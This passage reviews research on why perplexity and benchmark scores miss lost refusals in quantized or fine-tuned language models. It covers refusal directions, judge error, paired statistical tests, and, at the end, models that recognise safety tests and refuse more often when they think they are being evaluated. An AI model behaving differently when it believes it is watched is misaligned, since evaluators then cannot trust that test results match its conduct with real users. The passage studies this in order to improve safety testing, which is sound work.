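A refusal test of one fine-tuned copy also covers less than a test of one quantized file, because repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed can change the result. Cao and colleagues repeated each training run with three seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Compliance differed between the seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds met the 10-point standard for weakened refusal and others did not. A developer who retrains with a new seed therefore has to repeat the refusal test.

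## Why refusal can change while capability holds, and which signals predict it

Rounding and further training change a model's weights in very different ways, but either can cause the model to lose refusals while keeping its capability scores. This happens partly because a capability metric averages thousands of predictions, while only a few determine whether the model refuses.

### A few tokens in a long average

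Suppose a test text has 100,000 tokens, and 50 of them decide a refusal, such as the first word of a reply to a harmful request. A modification lowers the log-probability of each of those 50 tokens by 2 nats and leaves the others alone. This divides their probabilities by about 7.4, so a refusal word that had a 90 percent chance now has a 12 percent chance. The mean loss rises by

50 × 2 / 100,000 = 0.001 nats per token

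and perplexity goes from 10.00 to 10.01. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B whose perplexity rose by about 3 percent lost 0.028 nats per token. A developer who accepts that copy would not notice a loss 28 times smaller. Encyclopedia text would also contain even fewer tokens that decide a refusal.

Perplexity can also stay the same because increases and decreases in token likelihood cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) plotted the change in log-likelihood for each token of an encyclopedia text under four quantization methods. The changes looked like random noise, positive about as often as negative. Such noise, however large, leaves perplexity unchanged, though the researchers offer this only as an analogy for what compression does.

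Differences don't cancel out in Kullback–Leibler divergence because each one adds to it, but people usually report its average over all tokens. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed grew roughly with the square root of the divergence.

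Suppose two copies of a model both have an average divergence of 0.01. In the first, every token diverges by 0.01, while in the second, one token in a hundred diverges by 1 and the rest don't diverge. The average square root of the divergence is 0.1 for the first copy and 0.01 for the second, so the second should change about a tenth as many choices. But the second copy is still more dangerous if the choices it changes include the openings of refusals.

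Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, is easier to interpret than divergence. The share of changed choices was typically 1.05 times the total variation. When Almeida Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, the copy with more changed choices had the lower divergence in 11 percent of cases and the lower total variation in 1 percent. But total variation is also an average, so it doesn't show which choices changed.

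### The opening of a reply

The first few tokens of a reply mostly determine whether a model refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then had base models, which had no safety training, continue replies that began with the first words of a refusal. The table shows how often the complete reply was harmful.

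| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A model without safety training therefore behaves much like a safe one once its reply has opened with a refusal. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat models' predictions with the base models' on the same harmful answers. The predictions differed far more on the first few tokens than on later ones, which suggests that safety training mostly changed how replies begin. The researchers think this happens because people rarely write training examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses, and because a model that always opens with a refusal is seldom penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

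Even a perplexity test on the model's own refusals would dilute a change in their first few tokens, because perplexity averages over all tokens. One refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long. If the log-probability of each of its first three tokens fell by 2 nats, perplexity on that reply would rise by less than 2 percent.

These models are old, and later work shows that refusal does not have to be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on safety examples in stages. Between token positions 20 and 100, these models suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as models given standard training. A small change to the opening would probably do less harm in such a model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state indicates harmful content more clearly as a harmful reply gets longer. The researchers got a much clearer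 signal from a reinserted copy of the marker that opens the assistant's turn than from the reply's own words. A model can therefore still represent a reply as harmful while continuing to write it.

### One direction in the activations

Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A direction is a fixed weighting of those numbers, and the weighted sum, called the projection, measures how far the activations lie along that direction. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models, meaning that it is a causal step in producing a refusal and not merely a sign of one. A modification could then change refusal by shifting the activations along one direction among thousands, with little effect on arithmetic or grammar.

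Quantization seems to leave the refusal direction nearly intact. Kadadekar compared the refusal direction in each AWQ and GPTQ copy with the original's and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every case, or an angle of less than about 14 degrees. According to Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili had earlier found a similarity above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ copies. But the angle doesn't measure how far a harmful request moves the model's activations along the direction. A copy could keep the direction exactly and still have a smaller projection onto it for every harmful request.

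Refusal also seems to be separate from recognising harm. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which harmfulness and refusal had different directions in the model's activations, and jailbreaks could suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained. Cao and colleagues' study of fine-tuned copies likewise reports that harmfulness could still be read from the activations of models that had begun to comply with harmful requests. A copy may therefore pass a test of whether it recognises harmful requests even though it has stopped refusing them.

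### A small part of the weights

Kadadekar also cites a 2024 pruning study by Wei and colleagues as evidence that safety behaviour depends on sparse or structured parts of a model. If a small set of weights matters a lot for refusal and little for anything else, damaging those weights would barely change a benchmark score. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ could make such damage more likely, because they choose their rounding to preserve the model's output on ordinary sample text, where errors in weights that matter mainly for harmful requests have little effect.

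Kadadekar's measurements partly support this. In each layer examined, the study took the 5 percent of neurons (the units that produce the activations) whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and labelled them safety-associated. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the label rests on a correlation, and a neuron that responds to harmful prompts may help the model recognise the topic without affecting refusal.

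Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, make a related argument about a model's output. They say that the effect of safety training is concentrated in the few predictions where the chat model and its base model differ most, so a method that weighs all predictions equally fails to protect it. Their own method, CAQ, gives extra weight to those predictions. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights and activations stored at 4 bits in the compressed versions:

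| Version | Perplexity | Average of 11 ability tests | SafetyBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 16-bit | 6.14 | 67.2 | 50.3 |
| Chat model, 16-bit | 7.23 | 68.0 | 62.6 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0 | 54.8 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3 | 57.5 |
| CAQ | 8.41 | 65.5 | 60.1 |

Among the four existing methods, lower perplexity and higher ability always went with higher safety accuracy, even though the researchers present their results as evidence that perplexity and safety are decoupled. This pattern does not hold for CAQ, which was designed to protect safety, or for the base model, which has the best perplexity and the worst safety score. SafetyBench measures accuracy on safety questions, which may depend more on general ability than refusal does. The results suggest that a capability metric gives some warning when compression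 does broad damage but is less useful when the damage is selective.

In Fleming and DeMets's terms for medical surrogates, perplexity fails here mainly because it is insensitive to the effect, like the laboratory test that missed the benefit of gamma-interferon. It is also off the causal pathway. Broad damage is only one of several ways a model can lose refusals, and perplexity responds mainly to that damage. A rounding error that pushes the model along its refusal direction is closer to the CAST case, where the drugs caused harm through a mechanism that the surrogate did not capture.

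### Four internal probes

If refusal depends on a few tokens, one direction or a small set of neurons, measuring those should predict a loss of refusal better than perplexity does. Kadadekar tested this on the audit's six 16-bit original models and their 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, checking whether each probe separated the hidden-danger copies from the rest.

| Probe | What it measures | Separation of hidden-danger copies |
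|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible first words | None found (p = 0.61) |
| Refusal direction | How far the direction has turned from the original's | None found (p = 0.61) |
| Calibration drift | Changes in how confident the model is | None found (p = 0.79 or higher) |
| Safety-associated neurons | How much more quantization error they have than other neurons | None found (p = 0.98) |

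The safety-associated neurons did have extra error, but it was about as large in copies that kept their refusals as in copies that lost them. The extra error may help explain why quantization can affect refusal at all, but a developer can't use it to identify which copies have lost their refusals.

These results come from too few copies to rule out a useful relationship. Across 11 compressed copies, the similarity of the refusal direction had a correlation of −0.14 with Kadadekar's index of refusal wording, which is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The entropy probe measured only how spread out the first-word probabilities were, so it would not detect a switch from a confident "I cannot" to an equally confident "Sure".

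### The wording of refusals

Kadadekar's index, which tracks changes in the openings and length of a copy's refusals, worked better than any of the probes. The study scaled the change in each of the index's four features from 0 to 1 across all copies, then calculated

index = w₁ × change₁ + w₂ × change₂ + w₃ × change₃ + w₄ × change₄

The weights w are proportional to how strongly each feature correlated with lost refusals. A copy with an index below 0.10 is low-risk, and one at 0.40 or above is high-risk. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the standard opening fell by about 34 percentage points, the share of unique openings rose by about 41 points, and the average refusal became 68 tokens longer. Its index was 0.43. Copies that lost refusals had usually lost their standard openings too, which fits the finding that refusal depends on a reply's first words.

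The index flagged all ten hidden-danger and near cases, while the best single feature, the share of unique openings, flagged nine. A simpler rule, flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, 3-bit or 2-bit copy, would also have caught all ten and required testing 23 copies, compared with 22 under the index. Like the index, that rule is fitted to the copies it is judged on, but it needs only the name of the format.

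The index can also fail when a model stops refusing entirely. Kadadekar looked for public data to check the index against and found none that compared compressed copies of one model. A trial run on replies from two different models, one of which never refused, gave an index of 0, nominally the lowest risk, although the program marked the features as missing because there were no refusals to describe. The index would also need recalibrating for other languages, which matters because *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* found that nearly all quantization methods reduced safety on non-English jailbreak prompts, especially in Korean.

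### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya measured the projection that Kadadekar's angle leaves out. For each version of a model, the study recorded how far each prompt moved the model's state along the original's refusal direction, just before the model began to write. A lower projection should mean more compliance. The results for Qwen2.5-3B show both why the measure looks promising and why it fails:

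| Version and setting | Change in projection | Change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy, reply already begun | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Half the rounding error, reply already begun | −0.36 | +2.7 |
| Double the error, reply already begun | −2.16 | +10.7 |
| Mirrored error, reply already begun | +0.13 | −3.0 |
| MXFP4 copy, reply already begun | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| 4-bit copy, model opens the reply | −1.42 | −2.3 |

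The first four versions behaved as predicted. The MXFP4 copy showed most of the 4-bit copy's change in projection but did not become more compliant. One of the models with a random error did not become more compliant either. When the 4-bit copy opened its own replies to jailbreak prompts, its projection fell even further, but its compliance did not rise. Across the 15 versions tested with the reply already begun, the rank correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

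For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation was −0.54 across 14 versions, which is barely significant (p = 0.047). But in the version with double the rounding error, which had the largest fall in compliance, the projection moved in the opposite direction from what the correlation would predict. Projection may be part of the mechanism, but the same movement evidently has different effects across prompts and versions.

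*Silent Alarm* reads more of the model's state at the same moment. It estimates the 100 words each layer is closest to producing and counts those about refusal, risk or illegality. The score is the probability that a forbidden request gets a higher count than a harmless request that sounds alarming, so 0.5 means the counts do not distinguish the two. The method needs one pass through each prompt, with no reply and no judge. Prosvirnin and colleagues applied it to six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and report that it separated models with strong internal safety from those with weak internal safety. They also warn that a model can recognise danger and still comply, which is the failure a developer most needs to catch.

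### Answer flips

Dutta and colleagues proposed a simpler way to compare a copy with its original. They count flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by no more than 2 percent, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only one method, an 8-bit form of GPTQ, caused few flips.

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 28 of the right answers (4 percent) become wrong. Of the 300 wrong answers, 60 (20 percent) change, and 28 of those happen to become right. Accuracy is still 70 percent, though 56 answers have switched between right and wrong. In practice, wrong answers do change more often than right ones. When Dutta and colleagues stored Llama-2-70B-chat at 4 bits, 5.0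 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones changed on a general knowledge test.

Copies with many flips also did worse in a test of open-ended conversation, so flips are a better sign of general change than accuracy is. But none of the study's ten tasks tested refusal. Even for refusal, counting flips alone can mislead a developer. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies received different labels from their originals on 15.8 and 11.5 percent of prompts, but overall compliance did not change significantly.

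Conversely, a model's refusal rate can rise even as it stops refusing some harmful prompts. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Llama 3.1 8B with a 3-bit cache refused 76.6 percent of 320 harmful prompts, up from 65.3 percent. It also complied with 12 percent of the prompts it had refused before quantization, so it lost about 25 refusals and gained about 61. A developer who needs particular requests refused has to check both the overall refusal rate and the share of earlier refusals that were lost.

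### Decision margins

A margin is more informative than a flip because the tester can measure it before compressing the model. If the original model has a 99 percent chance of refusing and a 1 percent chance of complying, the margin is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. If the chances are 55 and 45 percent, the margin is only about 0.2.

Good evidence shows that small margins predict flips. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested models that choose between options. One original model gave its preferred option less than a 70 percent chance on 16.3 percent of questions, and those questions accounted for 90 percent of the flips in its Q4_K_M copy. Confident answers occasionally flip too. A copy in another 4-bit format changed 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had been at least 90 percent confident.

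Kaya cites a 2026 study by Razan and Shivam, which found that the refusals that broke under 4-bit quantization were the ones the model held most weakly at full precision. Predictions based on random noise of the same kind underestimated how many would break. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that quantization shrinks margins, and they suggest that developers should first test the requests a model refuses most weakly.

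A developer still can't tell from the original model's margins whether a copy will refuse more or less often. Almeida Felicio found that compression lowered the margins of fragile choices in ordinary text almost exactly as often as it raised them. In Kaya's copies, lost and gained refusals did not largely cancel out, as they would have if refusals behaved the same way, and the direction of the change depended on the particular rounding error. A developer could measure the margins again in the copy, but this requires running it on harmful requests, and a margin at the first word can miss a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then complies.

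### Using a signal to start a test or to skip one

A signal that triggers a refusal test can be fairly crude, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary test. The wording index, a large change in projection, many small refusal margins, and a sharp rise in perplexity or flips are all reasonable triggers. A developer needs a much better signal to skip the test, because each time the signal misses a change in refusal, the developer releases an unchecked copy.

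Kullback–Leibler divergence on harmful requests comes closest, since a small enough value mathematically limits how far refusal can change. At 4 bits the limit is usually too loose to help. Almeida Felicio's simply rounded 4-bit models had a median divergence of 0.108 nats per token. If the figure were the same on replies to harmful requests, the total over the first 20 tokens would be 2.16, and the limit on the change in refusal would be

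√(2.16 / 2) = 1.04

or more than 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing.

Researchers have checked the other signals on only a few models, mostly the ones used to design the signals. Several also save little work. The wording index is calculated from the copy's replies to harmful requests, so the developer has to do most of a refusal test before calculating it. In Kadadekar's study, skipping the labels would have saved less than a third of the computing time for the safety tests.

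Margins may be most useful for choosing which requests to include in the direct test. A developer could pick requests that the original model only narrowly refuses, where a change is most likely to appear, and add a random sample of the others to catch the occasional request that the original confidently refuses but the modified model answers.

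## How well refusal tests themselves measure safety

A refusal test is also a surrogate. The outcome that matters is harm to people, and a model could refuse every request on a tester's list and still help someone who words a harmful request differently. Direct testing therefore replaces one surrogate with another, but refusal is more directly connected to harm than perplexity is, because complying with a harmful request is one of the steps by which a model contributes to harm.

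### From refusal to harm

A rough formula shows where refusal fits:

expected harm = number of harmful requests × share the model complies with × extra harm from each compliant reply

A refusal test estimates the second factor, how often the model complies with harmful requests. Compressing a model does not change what people ask it, and if its capability has held, its compliant replies are about as useful to a criminal as before. Expected harm then changes roughly in proportion to the compliance rate, so a rise from 10 to 20 percent would roughly double the harm. Lost refusals are therefore more dangerous when the model stays capable, because a model that could no longer write working instructions would do less harm when it complied.

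Some kinds of harmful request are much more common than others, so Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying a model's compliance rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1 percent of its hate requests. In a collection of real chats, about 0.05 percent of queries were about self-harm and 0.14 percent were hateful. This works out at about 1 compliant reply per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate, a much larger relative gap than the one between the compliance rates of 2.2 and 4.9 percent. These estimates don't account for how serious each reply would be.

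To measure the third factor, researchers have to study people. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose comparing people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model on its own, and people who also have the model. They call the gain from the model "harmful capability uplift" and express it as a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model / performance without it

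If people complete 10 percent of a task without the model and 30 percent with it, the uplift is 3. But researchers can't ask volunteers to build weapons, so they use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and performance on those tasks is a surrogate too. Because large trials can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new model versions from benchmark scores and using human trials as spot checks. Researchers would need to validate those predictions across many models. A developer who releases several compressed copies of a model can't run a human trial on each, so refusal is usually the closest outcome to harm that the developer can practically measure.

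### What safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most test a narrow part of safety. They call their counts indicative because people classified the benchmarks by hand.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only known risks, chosen in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Uses isolated requests with one reply each | 143 | 68% |
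| Bases its definitions on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

Yu and colleagues call a safety benchmark's score a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because the benchmark reduces safety to a set of prompts and then reduces the model's replies to a number. A pass/fail rate, for example, counts an insult and a bomb recipe as equal failures.

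A developer can still use such a benchmark to detect a loss of refusal. If a modified copy complies with 20 percentage points more of the listed requests than its original, the loss is real even if the list is incomplete. A steady refusal rate is weaker evidence of safety, because it covers only the kinds of request on the list. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate, for instance, stayed steady after training on bad advice that made its behaviour worse in other ways. Direct testing therefore has to include the behaviours that a modification might affect.

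### How much the scoring method matters

Safety scores also depend on how the tester labels replies. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used their comparison of five benchmarks on 13 models to test whether labeling affects scores more than the choice of prompts does.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scoring methods when the prompts stayed the same, and 9.9 points across sets of prompts when the scoring method stayed the same. The scoring method mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, a result they call suggestive because the sample is small.

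The scoring methods disagreed most about borderline replies. Some treated any substantial explanation of a harmful technique as unsafe, while others required usable instructions. A refusal followed by a discussion of the topic could also count as safe or unsafe, depending on the method. JailbreakBench's method, which requires specific harmful details, gave the most consistent results across prompt sets.

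Khan and Hadfield-Menell then checked whether benchmarks that use the same name for a kind of harm measure the same thing. If they do, the rankings of models on fraud, for example, should be more similar across two benchmarks than the rankings on fraud and other categories are within one benchmark.

| Kind of harm | Correlation between benchmarks, same harm | Correlation within a benchmark, different harms |
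|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only 4 of the 10 kinds of harm passed this check, three of them by less than 0.01. A developer who finds no loss on one benchmark's privacy prompts therefore has little basis for a general claim about privacy.

Testing a copy and its original with the same prompts and judge avoids much of this disagreement, but some labels still change for reasons unrelated to safety.

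### Labels that change without a loss of safety

Kaya measured how many labels change when a model is barely altered. Running the same weights twice on 100 prompts gave identical replies, so the software added no randomness. An 8-bit copy predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as its original but wrote different replies to most prompts. These are the results for harmful requests where the reply had already begun:

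| Comparison with the original | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit: identical replies | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit: changed labels | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| 8-bit: change in compliance (points) | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit: changed labels | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 4-bit: change in compliance (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Label churn is the share of labels that change in either direction. The 8-bit copies showed churn even though their compliance did not change significantly. Kaya attributes this churn to near-ties between possible tokens early in a reply, where a tiny disturbance can change one token and everything after it.

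The 4-bit copy of Llama shows why churn, the share of prompts whose labels change, is a poor measure of damage. Its labels differed from the original's on 104 of 562 prompts, but 52 changed towards compliance and 52 away from it. When Kaya sampled tokens according to the models' probabilities, labels differed between two runs of the original Llama on 18.9 percent of prompts, and between the original and the 4-bit copy on 19.4 percent.

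### Checking the judge

A common way to check a judge model is to compare it with another judge or with people. Raw agreement can look impressive when one label is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In Kadadekar's audit, the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the same label as the main judge 89.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.873 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Agreement was 91.1 percent on plain harmful requests, 86.1 percent on jailbreaks and 73.8 percent on questions about common misconceptions. Sonnet was stricter about harmful replies that came with a disclaimer. None of the ten hidden-danger and near cases changed category, so one judge's quirks probably didn't produce them. However, Kadadekar had no human labels to check for mistakes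 that both judges made.

Kaya had human labels, and they gave a very different estimate from the judge's. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, the rise in harmful replies was 6.2 points based on the judge's labels, 11.0 based on those of the safety classifier Llama Guard, and 19.4 based on the human labels. The copy became less safe in this test by all three measures, but a developer with a 10-point limit would accept it on the judge's figure and reject it on either of the others.

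Much of the disagreement came from replies that Kaya's limit of 128 tokens had cut off. Many began like a refusal, then started to comply just before the end. The judge tended to count a reply as complying only if it contained harmful content, whereas the human labelers counted one that had clearly begun to provide it. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9 percent of the cut-off replies and 12.9 percent of the others.

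The human estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. Kaya, the only human labeller, labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge had rated differently, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which it had rated neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 pairs therefore stood for about 16 prompts, so changing one label among them could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

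### When judge error distorts a comparison

A judge can be inaccurate and still give a useful comparison, as long as it is equally accurate on both versions. Schultzberg shows this with two numbers. For a refusal test, sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and specificity is the share of compliant replies that it labels as compliance. If a model's true refusal rate is p, the judge reports

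measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

When the developer subtracts the original's rate from the copy's, the constant at the start cancels:

measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so every measured change is 15 percent smaller than the true change but in the same direction.

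The constant no longer cancels if the judge's accuracy differs between the versions. In Schultzberg's example, adapted here to refusals, the copy actually refuses 2 percentage points more often than the original. In the last column, the judge detects 87 percent of the copy's refusals instead of 90.

| Version | True refusal rate | Measured, judge equally accurate | Measured, judge less sensitive to the copy |
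|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.00% | 58.55% | 58.55% |
| Copy | 65.00% | 60.25% | 58.30% |
| Change (points) | +2.00 | +1.70 | −0.25 |

A gain of 2 points now looks like a small loss. More prompts would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Compression could cause this problem by changing how a model refuses. Many of Kadadekar's damaged copies had lost the usual refusal openings. A judge that relied on those openings would miss more of a damaged copy's refusals than of the original model's, and so exaggerate the drop in refusals. Simple keyword checks are especially vulnerable. For one of Kadadekar's copies, the refusal rates from text patterns and from the judge model differed by 65 percentage points.

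If sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than 3 points between the versions, these differences can shift the measured change by at most 3 points, apart from the usual shrinkage. A developer can estimate the differences by having people label a sample of replies from both versions without telling them which version produced each reply.

Shrinkage alone may explain most of the gap between 6.2 and 19.4 points in Kaya's study. If the human labels are correct, the judge caught about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the rest. If it was equally accurate on both versions, the measured rise would be about 0.45 times the true rise, so a true rise of 19.4 points would appear as about 9.

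### A sound comparison

A sound test gives both versions the same prompts. Only the prompts with different labels affect the change in the refusal rate, so when the change is small, the 95 percent interval depends on churn and the number of prompts, n:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(churn / n)

With 562 prompts and 10 percent of labels changing,

1.96 × √(0.10 / 562) = 0.026

or about ±2.6 points. If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the runs as independent samples, the margin of error could be as large as ±5.8 points.

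An 8-bit copy of the model, run through the same test as a control, shows how much the answers are likely to change after a harmless alteration. If its refusal rate also shifts clearly, the developer should suspect the test setup or the 8-bit copy before blaming 4-bit storage.

Including harmless prompts in a refusal test helps explain why a model's refusal rate changed. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies more often than the original did, and refused fewer plainly safe requests (19.6 percent, against 26.0). The second change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but together the two suggest that the copy was more willing to comply in general. If it had complied with more harmful requests but refused more safe ones, it would have become worse at telling them apart.

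Finally, the developer has to set the margin for an acceptable change before seeing the results. Someone who has already measured a loss of 4 points will be tempted to set the margin at 6. Kaya called two versions equivalent only if the 90 percent interval for the change lay entirely within the 5-point margin. Statisticians use 90 percent because the rule amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one for too large a rise and one for too large a fall. With 562 prompts and 10 percent churn, a copy passes if its measured change is less than about 2.8 points.

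A small test will often fail a copy that hasn't changed at all. With 200 prompts and the same churn, such a copy would pass only about 45 percent of the time. For it to pass 95 percent of the time, the developer needs

n ≈ churn × (3.6 / margin)²

prompts, where the margin is a fraction, so 5 points is 0.05.

| Margin (points) | Prompts needed at 10 percent churn | Prompts needed at 18 percent churn |
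|---|---|---|
| 5 | 520 | 940 |
| 3 | 1,440 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 3,250 | 5,850 |

These numbers apply to one overall rate. A developer who wants the same assurance for fraud, malware and privacy separately needs about that many prompts for each.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers also use equivalence tests with preset bounds in uplift studies, and that they register their plans in advance. Such care is uncommon in AI testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

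### Models that recognise a test

Using refusal tests to measure safety assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users, but some models can tell the two apart. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to identify which conversations came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, people scored 0.819, and models with two billion weights or fewer scored close to 0.5. Much of the ability came from recognising the format of test questions. When the researchers separated format from purpose, the best score fell to 0.622.

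A model's refusal rate can differ greatly between replies that mention a test and replies that don't. For *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave 55 harmful prompts to Qwen3-32B and collected 500 replies to each. They chose prompts that often led the model to mention a test. The model refused 34.7 percent of the time when its written reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8 percent when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. But the prompts that look most like safety tests may also be the most obviously harmful, and the model might have refused those anyway.

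Effects are smaller in experiments that change what a model is told. When Nayan and colleagues added a line to harmful prompts stating that a grader would assess the reply, average compliance across 35 models fell from 18.0 to 13.2 percent. A line stating that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2 percent. Models may therefore become more careful after either kind of warning, whether or not they think they are being tested.

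In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences. They then held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level for the other sentences. Remarks about tests almost disappeared. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in replies that contained no such remark. The loss of the remarks accounted for only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusal, while about half came from the neurons' direct effect on the model's refusal direction. Recognising a test and refusing seem to share some internal mechanisms, so a change in both does not prove that one caused the other.

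The evidence is mixed on whether remarks about tests change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such remarks had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that they made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

If models do refuse more often when they recognise a test, the test will overstate how often they refuse real users. Comparing a copy with its original can still be sound if both recognise the test equally often, much as a judge's errors matter less when they affect both versions equally. Suppose instead that the copy recognises the test much more often. If both versions refuse 80 percent of harmful requests when they recognise a test, but otherwise the original refuses 35 percent and the copy 25 percent, the copy could score higher on the test even though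 it refuses real users less often.

| Version (invented figures) | Recognises the test | Refusal rate in the test | Refusal rate with real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% of prompts | 44% | 35% |
| Copy | 40% of prompts | 47% | 25% |

The copy looks 3 points safer but refuses real users 10 points less often. This risk is greater for fine-tuning than for compression, because training can clearly change how often a model recognises tests. Feng and colleagues compared three training stages of the OLMo 3 models and found that remarks about tests were much more common after the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

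Direct refusal tests are therefore not enough on their own for models that can recognise them. Capability scores don't solve this problem, because they don't measure how a model treats harmful requests outside a test. A developer can make the test harder to recognise by using the wording and format of real requests, as Yu and colleagues recommend, and can count how often each version mentions testing in its replies. But Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so even if the counts are equal, one version may have recognised the test more often.
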